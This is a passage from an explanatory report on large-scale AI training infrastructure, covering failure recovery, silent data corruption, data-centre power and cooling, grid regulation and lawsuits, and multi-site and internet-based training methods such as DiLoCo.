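The rule leaves out restart time. Salpekar and colleagues measured each stage of a restart at Meta. Finding a replacement server could take up to five minutes. Reconnecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, but reconnecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one.

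On 32,000 chips, Meta still spent 95% to 97% of the time on useful training, a share engineers call effective training time. At 100,000 chips, a restart took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time. The effective share would be lower still, because the cluster also has to repeat some steps.

Keeping spare servers switched on and tested removes much of the wait for a replacement. In ByteDance's tests on 16,384 GPUs, such standbys made recovery up to 10.87 times as fast. The 504-chip cluster kept three of its 63 servers, about 5%, as spares. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that larger systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity, based on two and a half years of records from a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. Each of that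 system's GPU servers was available 99.5% of the time, but one GPU fault put a server out of use for 23 hours.

Google also uses its optical switches to bypass broken blocks of chips. Without the switches, each server would have to be available more than 99.9% of the time for large jobs to run efficiently, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026).

### Slow chips and silent errors

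A chip that has stopped is fairly easy to find, but one that has only become slow may report no error. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which slow hardware affected 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 chips and delayed them by about 35% on average. Another study it cites, by Lin and colleagues, found that delays of this kind wasted 10.4% of all GPU hours, but traced most of them to unevenly divided work and pauses in the software, which replacing hardware would not fix.

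Meta finds slow chips with a tool that measures how long each chip spends exchanging data with the others. Fast chips reach an exchange early and wait, while the slowest arrives last and hardly waits, so the chip with the shortest total time is probably the slow one. Meta also uses the tool to find the cause when a job hangs. When engineers injected about 1,500 faults to test it, the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

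Silent data corruption is harder to deal with because a faulty chip produces a wrong number without raising an error. When the chips average their gradients, the mistake spreads to every copy of the model. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the usual cause is a hidden hardware defect that shows up only under certain conditions or after long use. In 2023, Google expected such errors to affect its Gemini training every week or two.

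Just seven servers caused the 37 interruptions from numerical errors in Meta's later job, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. ByteDance needed over eight hours of stress testing to find the machines that caused one such error.

*TrainSDC* (2026) reports experiments in which the effects of some artificial faults faded as training continued, while other faults did lasting harm. Errors in the calculations that determine which earlier words the model attends to were among the more persistent.

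To find faulty machines, Meta's engineers run the same short piece of training several times on single servers. They set the software so that healthy hardware always gives identical results, which requires switching off some speed optimisations. Any server whose results differ is suspect. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It looks for suspicious changes to the parameters and repeats only the latest training step. In experiments with simulated faults, it reduced the harm they caused.

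### Training on without the failed part

Data parallelism can keep a cluster training when one copy of the model drops out, because the other copies can carry on. Google used this for *Gemini 2.5* (2025). When part of the system failed, training paused for tens of seconds, then continued at about 97% of its normal speed. Previously, waiting for healthy machines took ten minutes or more. Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. About half of the remaining time went on these pauses, and the other half on rare cases in which the method failed.

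Salpekar and colleagues describe Meta's version, which divides the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. With smaller groups, the cluster would lose less capacity when a chip fails, but the model's data would take up more of each chip's memory. After a failure, the healthy groups keep training while software rebuilds the broken one.

The rebuilt group then has to catch up without delaying the others. During one step, it copies the latest parameters from a healthy group, and at the end of that step it contributes a gradient of zero. It still receives the combined gradient from the other groups, so it makes the same update as they do and starts the next step with an identical model.

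Meta tested this once, for a short time, on 98,000 H100s in 12 groups. If recovery stops the cluster for three minutes in every 18 and it works with 11 groups for another seven, effective training time is

**(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%**

That is a large improvement on 44%, but the test itself went less well. The failure stopped training for about three minutes, and the run lost another 100 seconds when the group returned. With nearly five minutes lost, the same calculation gives about 71%. The team later found fixes for two delays that would bring the total close to three minutes, but had not yet repeated the test at full scale.

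Losing groups also changes how much data each step uses, which might harm the model. In tests with small models on 256 chips, frequent failures caused some fluctuation but made no clear difference to the final result. This is less certain for a model with trillions of parameters.

Reinforcement learning brings other problems. In the *Nemotron 3 Ultra* work, 56% of software failures came from the programs that generate the model's attempts and 36% from the tools and isolated test environments those attempts use. To resume such work, the system must load a checkpoint of the parameters and, as *Belayer* (2026) explains, also restore the files and running programs in each environment to the point the model had reached.

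### Newer chips and the skill of the operator

Public evidence does not show that newer chips fail less often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that H100s had memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s. For the newer B200, *From Detection to Recovery* lists 17 failures among 504 chips in 55 days, or about 0.6 per 1,000 chip-days, compared with 0.47 for the H100s used to train Llama 3. But 17 failures are too few to tell the two rates apart, and the companies counted failures differently.

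In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that no one had yet completed a large training run on Nvidia's rack of 72 GB200 chips, partly because the copper connections between the chips were unreliable. The problems were evidently manageable, since OpenAI's largest clusters used GB200s by May 2026. Failures in such a rack can still be more disruptive because one fault may affect many connected machines at once, according to Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*.

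There is much better evidence that operators can reduce failures on the hardware they already have. Assuming eight chips per server, Meta's later job had about 0.29 interruptions per 1,000 chip-days, some 40% below Llama 3's rate. Meta's engineers had become quicker to remove malfunctioning GPUs. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of newly introduced chips whose availability rose from 86.3% to 98.3% as automatic fault handling improved. Between March and July, the longest failure-free run of a large job on that cluster increased from 24 to 80 hours. According to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), the developers of a small Chinese model reduced the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by tackling recurring faults.

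The companies reported these results themselves, and *FailBench* (2026) notes that no published study had compared the main recovery methods on the same cluster. ByteDance's best figure, 97% effective training time over three months, comes from a job on 9,600 GPUs, where failures are much rarer than on 100,000.

Even so, 100,000 chips at 44% effective training time do only as much useful work as 55,000 of the same chips at 80%. An operator who cannot recover quickly from failures may therefore gain more from better software and trained staff than from tens of thousands of extra chips.

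## Power, cooling and the electricity grid

Power has overtaken chip supply as the main limit on AI data centres, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a 150 MW Meta site with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, in enough detail to trace how electricity enters the site and how heat leaves it.

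### From the substation to the chip

High-voltage electricity arrives at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. At Meta's site, it then goes through main switchboards that can each supply about 3 MW, then smaller switchboards, and finally panels with a limit of 197.5 kW. One panel can feed about four racks of AI chips. Power supplies in each rack convert the electricity to the direct current that chips need, and lose about 4% of it as heat.

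Each device along this path has its own power limit. A panel can run 10% over its limit for 17 minutes before its circuit breaker trips, but 40% over for only about a minute. Meta's software averages each device's load over seven seconds. When the average reaches 97% of the device's limit, the software slightly lowers the power of all the AI chips the device supplies. Sharply cutting power to a few chips would save as much, but those chips would delay the whole training run.

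Some of a site's power goes unused because different types of rack need different amounts. Some of Meta's switchboards had plenty of spare capacity while others were nearly full, which left up to 10% of the power unused. To balance the load, Meta would have had to move racks of AI chips and re-lay a great deal of optical fibre.

Meta also runs its GB200 chips below their maximum power of 1,200 W. In Meta's simulations, a limit of 1,000 W cut a chip's power by 17% but its performance by only 5%, so the same site could hold more chips and do about 9% more work. Meta planned for 960 W per chip and raised the limit to 1,020 W after measuring the real load. At 960 W, 83,000 chips draw about 80 MW, a little over half of the site's 150 MW. CPUs, switches, storage and cooling need most of the rest.

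### From the chip to the air

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Meta budgeted 56 kW for a rack of 36 chips running at 1,200 W each. At the same power per chip, Nvidia's 72-chip rack would draw about 112 kW, roughly ten times as much as the average rack in the Uptime survey.

Air cannot easily carry that much heat away. A 112 kW rack needs about six cubic metres of air every second if the air warms by 15°C on its way through. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat per degree as the same volume of air, so 1.8 litres per second would be enough. In liquid cooling, the liquid flows through metal plates attached to the hottest chips and is then piped away to be cooled.

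Meta's buildings had no chilled water for the racks, so Meta placed two racks of radiators and fans beside each rack of chips. These pass heat from the liquid that cools the chips to the air in the hall, and the building's ordinary cooling system then moves the heat outside. This let Meta use an existing type of building, but two out of every three racks hold cooling equipment.

Facility power is IT power plus what cooling, lighting and electrical losses take. Operators measure the overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), usually over a year:

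**PUE = energy used by the whole site ÷ energy used by its computing hardware**

A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead, and the 50% overhead in the Uptime sample corresponds to a PUE of 1.5. Meta planned 2.7 MW of each 3 MW switchboard for computing and 0.3 MW for cooling, which gives a ratio of 1.11, but for short periods in summer the cooling needed more power than planned. If a company announces a one-gigawatt site and means facility power, a ratio of 1.11 leaves 900 MW for computing, while a ratio of 1.5 leaves 667 MW.

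PUE does not measure how efficiently servers use their power. The power used by server fans counts as computing power, and so does the power used by chips doing nothing useful. An operator could even improve a site's PUE by running pointless calculations on idle chips. Some operators do run such calculations, but for a different reason.

### Why demand jumps during training

Demand at an ordinary data centre changes fairly gradually, because its users' requests rarely peak together. The chips in a training run compute together and then wait together. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) presents power readings from a large job on H100s at Microsoft. Chips can draw close to maximum power while they compute and close to idle power while they exchange gradients. Even when the exchange overlaps with computation, most runs still have some of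 it left to finish at the end of each step. Checkpoints cause further dips, and a failure that halts the job can remove most of its demand at once.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates the size of these swings. An H100 draws 700 W at full power and about 100 W when idle, and about 90% of the electricity from the grid gets through the power supplies. Seen from the grid, the swing is

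**(700 − 100) ÷ 0.9 = 667 W per chip**

If 100,000 chips all went from full power to idle at the same moment, demand would fall by an estimated 66.7 MW. The swings would be smaller in a run that overlaps computation and communication well. Newer chips use more power, so their swings can be larger. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) puts the swings at the largest sites at tens to hundreds of megawatts, with demand changing by more than 10 MW per second.

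Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. NVIDIA states that generators may need between one minute and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. A cluster will complete many training steps in that time, and the mismatch may cause spikes or sags in voltage for other customers.

Regular swings carry an additional risk, called resonance. Parts of a power system have natural frequencies, and small pushes at the right frequency can build up into large oscillations, as they do on a playground swing. Choukse and colleagues describe three ranges, here in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second:

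| Frequency | What oscillates |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Distant parts of the grid, against each other over long transmission lines |
| About 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same power station or in neighbouring ones |
| 7 Hz to over 100 Hz | Heavy parts of a turbine, which twist the shaft that joins them |

In the H100 readings, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, which overlaps with the first two ranges. Choukse and colleagues also warn that resonance could break a turbine's shaft. By their own figures this risk is less direct, because shaft frequencies start well above 3 Hz, although abrupt jumps in power also contain some faster oscillations. They give no example of a training run damaging a turbine. Their closest precedent is from January 2019, when a faulty power station in Florida caused oscillations of about 200 MW at the source. These did not seriously disrupt the grid,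 but they stopped only when the faulty unit was disconnected. A very large training job could produce bigger swings.

### Smoothing the load

Utilities can limit how fast a site's demand changes, how much it changes within about a second, and how much of the variation occurs at sensitive frequencies. Operators have three main ways to meet these limits.

| Method | How it works | Reported result | Main drawbacks |
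|---|---|---|---|
| Extra calculations | Software gives the chips dummy work during pauses | Training slows by less than 5% (Choukse and colleagues) or less than 3% (Ardestani and colleagues) | Wastes electricity |
| Power floor | The chip itself keeps drawing a minimum amount of power | 10.5% more energy in a simulation with the floor at 90% of rated power | Wastes electricity; the feature wears out with use |
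| Storage in the rack | Batteries or similar devices charge during pauses and discharge while the chips compute | A steadier load in simulation, with no energy spent on dummy work | Expensive, and takes up space |

The GB200's power floor cannot meet the strictest utility limits. It can be set no higher than 90% of rated power, and brief peaks can still reach 110%, so power can vary by 20% of the rating. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a 100 MW job whose utility allows a range of only 10 MW. Storage could absorb such swings, but covering the start and end of a job would take a lot of it, so they recommend using storage for the repeated swings and the chips' own controls for starts and stops.

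Meta's experience is the best evidence that smoothing works on a large cluster. Its software runs dummy calculations continuously, using up to 800 W per GB200, and reduces them when it detects that they are competing with the training run. Ardestani and colleagues report that the software eliminated the power pulses caused by training on a cluster the size of an entire site.

### What grid bodies have found

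The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has recorded oscillations and sudden drops in demand at large computing sites. Both can happen within seconds, too fast for grid operators to react (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*).

Sudden drops in demand are a separate problem from training swings. When a fault makes the grid's voltage dip, many data centres may disconnect at once to protect their equipment, leaving the grid with too much power. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that data centres on PJM, a grid in the eastern United States, cut their demand by 3 GW within seconds in 2026. That is about 45 times the estimated swing from 100,000 H100s. Ordinary data centres can disconnect this way too, and the evidence of harm to the grid is stronger for these drops than for resonance.

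NERC issued its highest level of alert about data centres in May 2026. It had examined 33,282 MW of data-centre demand, and grid models could not predict how 77% of it would behave during a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, replied that NERC's guidance should account for the equipment's technical limits and not single out one industry.

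In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file standards for large computing sites and rules for registering their operators. These are due by 31 December 2026, and a plan for further standards is due by 1 March 2027 (National Law Review, *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers*, 2026). The first standards passed NERC's final ballot in October (Patel, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, 2026). In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2 December 2026).

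### Getting power quickly: Colossus 2

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI measures this from when satellite images or permits show that construction has begun, and usually assumes that the first computers start working 150 days after the roof is finished. A site may start operating long before it reaches full size, so Epoch AI separately tracks the time from first power to one gigawatt. The date when a site passes one gigawatt is approximate, because a new permit or image may only appear after the site has grown well beyond that.

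Electrical equipment can take much longer to obtain than the building takes to construct. Waits for some large gas turbines exceed five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. Long waits for large transformers, which manufacturers mostly build to order, can delay a grid connection.

For Colossus 2, xAI used many smaller turbines on trailers. The data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, and the turbines are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to a legal complaint against xAI, the company installed them between August and December 2025. By April 2026 there were at least 27, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. They average about 18 MW each, so a gigawatt would take about 55.

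Delays in getting power are expensive because AI chips lose value even when idle. By April 2026, xAI had invested more than $20 billion in Colossus 2, according to CNA's *NAACP sues Musk's xAI, alleging illegal operation of gas turbines*. Spread over five years, a typical lifetime for AI chips, that is about $330 million a month. A month of electricity at 495 MW would cost about $69 million at 19 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average US price in Financial Express' *Who pays for AI?*. The comparison is rough, partly because the $20 billion also paid for things that last longer than chips. Still, paying twice the average price for electricity could be worthwhile if the power arrived a month or two sooner.

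Load swings are harder to manage at a site that generates its own power and has no connection to a larger grid. Batteries can help because they respond much faster than turbines. In *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling*, Ma, Sheng and colleagues (2026) simulated such a site and filled the dips in power use during checkpoints with inference work, which is more useful than dummy calculations. For dips of 1 to 3 MW, this reduced the largest frequency disturbance by 42% to 62% and left the batteries with much less surplus power to absorb. The method has not yet been shown to work on the far larger swings of a frontier cluster.

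#### The pollution case

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026, alleging that they built and ran the Southaven plant without the permits the Clean Air Act requires. The NAACP estimates that each year the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

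xAI argued that the turbines did not need permits because they were mobile. Mississippi's environmental regulator had written in July 2025 that it understood them to be mobile and temporary, since each would stay on a trailer. The company also argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue and that the law's provision for citizens' lawsuits was unconstitutional. State regulators later approved permits for the turbines, and Governor Tate Reeves backed the project.

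On 30 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown rejected all three of xAI's arguments and allowed the case to continue. She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would apply until the case is decided. The US Justice Department has also tried to stop the lawsuit. Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the court denied the department's motion to dismiss earlier in October, and that the department filed a claim asking for a declaration that it can end the case.

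### Connection queues and the Texas pause

Developers who want power from the grid face long queues. In August 2026, the main Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. The state's record peak demand, set that July, was 91 GW (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). The whole United States added 41 GW of generating capacity in 2024. Many of these projects will never be built, but grid planners can't easily tell which ones are serious.

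On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit every data centre waiting for a connection and to approve no more connections until the audit was finished. Developers must disclose their finances, owners, expected power and water use, and plans to limit the effect on neighbours. ERCOT postponed its first study of how much power it could allocate to a group of large projects (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). The commission had already asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, but only 28 replied (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*).

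The order may not apply to sites outside ERCOT's area or to those that generate all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). This could encourage developers to install their own turbines, which could lead to more disputes like the one over Colossus 2. Other developers may split a training run across several sites with smaller connections.

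In mid-August, Texas's pause on data centre grid connections was still in force, with no end date. *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* (National Law Review) notes that the order lists what developers must disclose but not what they must do to pass the audit. *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reported on 14 August that policy experts doubted the audit would slow construction much. Some local critics wanted binding laws. New York had gone further by imposing a statewide moratorium on data centres.

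### Who pays for grid upgrades

A large new site may need new power stations and transmission lines, and regulators have to decide whether the site's operator or all electricity customers should pay for them. If the operator closes the site early, other customers may have to pay the remaining cost. The proposed Ratepayer Protection Act would have set a national standard for users with a peak demand of 100 MW or more. It would have required state regulators to consider charging these users the full cost of the upgrades they made necessary.

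The House of Representatives passed the bill by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September 2026. It failed in the Senate two weeks later with 57 of the 60 votes it needed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate kills bill that could potentially shield Americans*. Most Democratic senators opposed it because it would have required states only to consider the standard, leaving them free to reject it. Some of them preferred the GRID Savings Act, which would require users of 150 MW or more to pay for the upgrades needed to connect them. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) supported the principle of the House bill but argued that it should cover large users in every industry.

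The bill's failure may not change much. According to analysts quoted in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026), more states were already adopting special tariffs for large users, and the bill would mostly have reinforced that trend. One Oregon utility has raised data centres' bills by 30% and cut residential customers' costs by 1.3%.

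## Training one model across several sites

A developer that cannot get enough power in one place can spread a training run over several smaller sites. A company can join its own data centres with dedicated optical fibre and train much as it would in a single cluster. If the links are slower, each site can train alone and combine its work with the others' only occasionally. Volunteers and small operators can also pool their chips over the public internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reserves "decentralised" for this case and calls a run "distributed" when one organisation coordinates several distant sites.

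### How much data has to travel, and how far

With data parallelism, two sites need to exchange gradients only once per step. Suppose each holds a copy of a model the size of Llama 3 405B and has to send all 810 GB of its gradients. With a ten-second step, the link must carry

**810 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 seconds = 648 Gbit/s**

in each direction. Eight sites in a ring all-reduce would need 1.75 times as much, or about 1,130 Gbit/s. If the two sites exchange data only once in 100 steps, the average falls to about 6.5 Gbit/s.

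These rates are minimums, because they let each transfer take up all the time until the next one. If the chips have to wait for the data, the time per transfer matters more:

| Link | Speed | Time to send 810 GB |
|---|---|---|
| A fully equipped pair of optical fibres | 51.2 Tbit/s | 0.13 seconds |
| One of the 64 channels in that pair | 800 Gbit/s | 8.1 seconds |
| A modest link between data centres | 5 Gbit/s | 22 minutes |
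| A home internet upload | 60 Mbit/s | 30 hours |

The fibre speeds come from Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, which also gives the delay in fibre as about 5 microseconds per kilometre. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts Microsoft's two largest linked training sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart. A signal therefore takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel between them.

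That delay hardly matters when it occurs once per ten-second step. But with tensor parallelism, Llama 3's chips had to combine results about 500 times per step. Over 700 miles, the delays would add 2.8 seconds to a six-second step, not counting the time to send the data. A company can buy more bandwidth, but it can't shorten the delay much, so it has to keep tensor parallelism inside each site.

### Sites joined by dedicated fibre

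Microsoft's Atlanta site, which began operating in October 2025, is the second in a family of AI data centres called Fairwater. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated wide-area network that joins it to the Wisconsin site and to older AI supercomputers. The company chose distant sites because of where land and power were available, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

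Microsoft says the network has 120,000 miles of fibre, some new and some repurposed from cables it already owned. That total is probably longer than the route, because network companies often count every strand in a cable separately. A single cable with 288 strands, a common size, would contain 120,000 miles of fibre after about 420 miles.

Microsoft says the sites can work together on a single training job, but it does not give the capacity of the links or name a model trained across both states. The network also lets the company move separate jobs to wherever chips are idle, which would be useful even if no training run ever used both sites.

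Google's first Gemini model was already trained across several sites, though the number of sites and the distance between them are unclear, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. For Gemini 2.5, Google used data parallelism across several nearby buildings, and Epoch AI suspects there were two to four. Slides by Kryś, Sharma and Egan also list Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as multi-site runs. In May 2025, NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

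Frontier runs no longer have to take place in a single building, but there is much less public evidence of a complete frontier run across sites hundreds of kilometres apart.

#### A ten-gigawatt example

Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training runs may need 4 to 16 GW by 2030. In October 2025, it analysed whether a 10 GW run could use 23 smaller sites instead of one. Each site would be next to a gas power plant in the eastern United States with about 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre would connect them.

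Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% utilisation, they could carry out 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the estimated training compute for Grok 4. The imagined model would have 72 trillion parameters and train on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, training would take about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.

At 16 bits per gradient, each exchange transfers about 1.15 million Gbit. A link of 6 million Gbit/s, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, would carry that in 190 milliseconds, plus 24 milliseconds for the signal to travel the distance. Even if computing stopped during each exchange, the run would take at most 5% longer.

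Such a network would cost about $410 million, including $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. That is small compared with the cost of the data centres, which would be about $90 billion for construction and another $150 billion for racks of chips.

The result depends heavily on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from research on smaller runs. With DeepSeek-V3's largest batch, 63 million tokens, the same run would need about 32 million steps of at most 0.27 seconds each, barely longer than the exchange takes. Overlapping the exchange with computation would hide some of the delay, but the conclusion is much less secure if very large batches train models poorly.

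Training across several sites also adds network links that can fail, and fibre that crosses state lines needs many permits. However, smaller sites may be easier to connect to the grid, because applications for 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process and utilities may prefer several smaller customers to one very large one. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to use multi-site training mainly for runs above 10 GW.

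### Exchanging updates less often

Sites with slower links need a method that works without an exchange at every step. The best known is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, from Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, called inner steps, without contacting the others.
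3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the sites average these differences.
4. An outer update moves the shared model by that average, plus some of the movement from earlier rounds (momentum). All sites adopt the result and begin again.

For example, suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and one site ends the round at 0.90 and another at 0.96. The parameter fell by 0.10 at one site and 0.04 at the other, an average of 0.07. A simple average would set the shared parameter to 0.93, and momentum may lower it further.

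DiLoCo differs from ordinary training, in which every gradient in a step is calculated from the same parameters. The sites' copies of the model diverge during a round, so each site calculates gradients from slightly different parameters, and the averaged model may be worse than one trained on all the data together.

In 2023, Douillard and colleagues trained small models on eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training, and reported equally good results. It was unclear whether the method would work as well on larger models.

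#### What it costs in model quality

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters. The copies of each model exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table gives the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, and how much it differs from the loss under ordinary data parallelism.

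| Parameters | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, 2 copies | DiLoCo, 4 copies | DiLoCo, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.508 (+0.7%) | 3.554 (+2.0%) | 3.621 (+3.9%) |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.657 (+0.2%) | 2.673 (+0.7%) | 2.698 (+1.7%) |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.323 (−0.1%) | 2.332 (+0.3%) | 2.351 (+1.1%) |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 (−0.2%) | 2.096 (+0.3%) | Not tested |

Using more copies makes the result worse, though the effect is smaller for larger models. However, the gap for four copies did not shrink between 2.4 billion parameters (0.26%) and 10 billion (0.29%). This may be because the researchers carefully tuned the settings for the smaller models but only predicted the best settings for the largest.

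Small differences in loss can take a lot of extra computing to close. By the study's own formula for ordinary training, closing the 1.1% gap at 2.4 billion parameters would take a model about 12% larger and about 25% more computing. Part of DiLoCo's success comes from the outer update itself, which improved results even with only one copy of the model. At 2.4 billion parameters, the single copy reached a loss of 2.317, and splitting the run eight ways gave a loss 1.5% higher than that.

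Charles and colleagues also simulated the bandwidth needed between sites to train Llama 3 405B, assuming each step took 26 seconds. For the chips to spend 95% of their time computing, ordinary training needed 324 Gbit/s, and DiLoCo with 100 inner steps needed 34 Gbit/s. At that target, DiLoCo reduced the required bandwidth about tenfold, although it reduced the number of exchanges a hundredfold.

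#### Streaming and decoupled versions

DiLoCo reduces the total data sent, but still sends all of it at the end of each round. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a version that divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. If a 405-billion-parameter model has 24 equal fragments and sends one per ten-second step, the link must carry 27 Gbit/s. Compressing each number from 16 bits to 4 reduces this to less than 7 Gbit/s.

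The sites still have to keep pace with each other, so one slow site delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's latest version, which removes that requirement. Each group of chips trains at its own speed and sends fragments of its copy of the model to a central program, which can update the shared model after receiving fragments from as few as one group. The program waits briefly for other groups if there is time to spare, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. A group that misses an update catches up later.

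The researchers also found that changes from different groups point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel out when averaged. With eight groups, the average change is about 35% (1/√8) as long as each group's change. The new method corrects for this by averaging the changes' lengths and directions separately. With 16 groups, it raised a small model's average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5.

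In the main quality test, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored 69.8 on text with decoupled training across eight groups and 70.1 with ordinary training. On images, the scores were 58.8 and 58.7 respectively. The results differed more after further training. The decoupled model scored lower on a test of general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) and higher on mathematics (35.4 against 23.8).

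The method also tolerates failures well. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a Google DeepMind post, describes a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. The cluster did 88% of its potential work with this method, compared with 27% for ordinary training on a system that cannot continue without its failed parts. A system that can continue without them, like the one Google used for Gemini 2.5, reached 58% in the same simulation.

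Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was about as fast as in a single data centre, while ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

These are the strongest public results so far, but they come from small models. The 5-billion-parameter run used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. A method that works at that size may still reduce model quality in a frontier run, and only a much larger test can show whether it does.

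### Training over the public internet

Volunteers' machines have slow connections and may drop out at any time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a training run like DeepSeek-V3's would take 5,000 years if machines exchanged gradients over home connections at every step.

Projects get around slow connections between sites mostly with DiLoCo and compression. For INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect, participants trained for 100 steps between exchanges and compressed their updates to 8 bits per value. They trained for about 38 minutes, then exchanged data for seven, so they spent 84% of the time training.

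DiLoCo requires each participant to hold a complete copy of the model, which rules out many home computers. Pluralis Research instead divides the layers among participants, as in pipeline parallelism, and compresses the activations they send by up to 100 times. This approach works better for larger models, because widening the layers increases computation faster than communication. Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

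As of December 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4 used roughly 1,000 times the top of that range. The largest active network Epoch AI found was Templar, which was training a 72-billion-parameter model at 9 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP/s. Microsoft's Atlanta site could run at over 300 times that rate.

The gap was closing, since the computing used in internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, they would meet in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies could find enough chips. It looked at two precedents:

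- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached a peak at which 100 days of work would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the estimate for GPT-4.
- Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could pay for a gigawatt AI site, capable of a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

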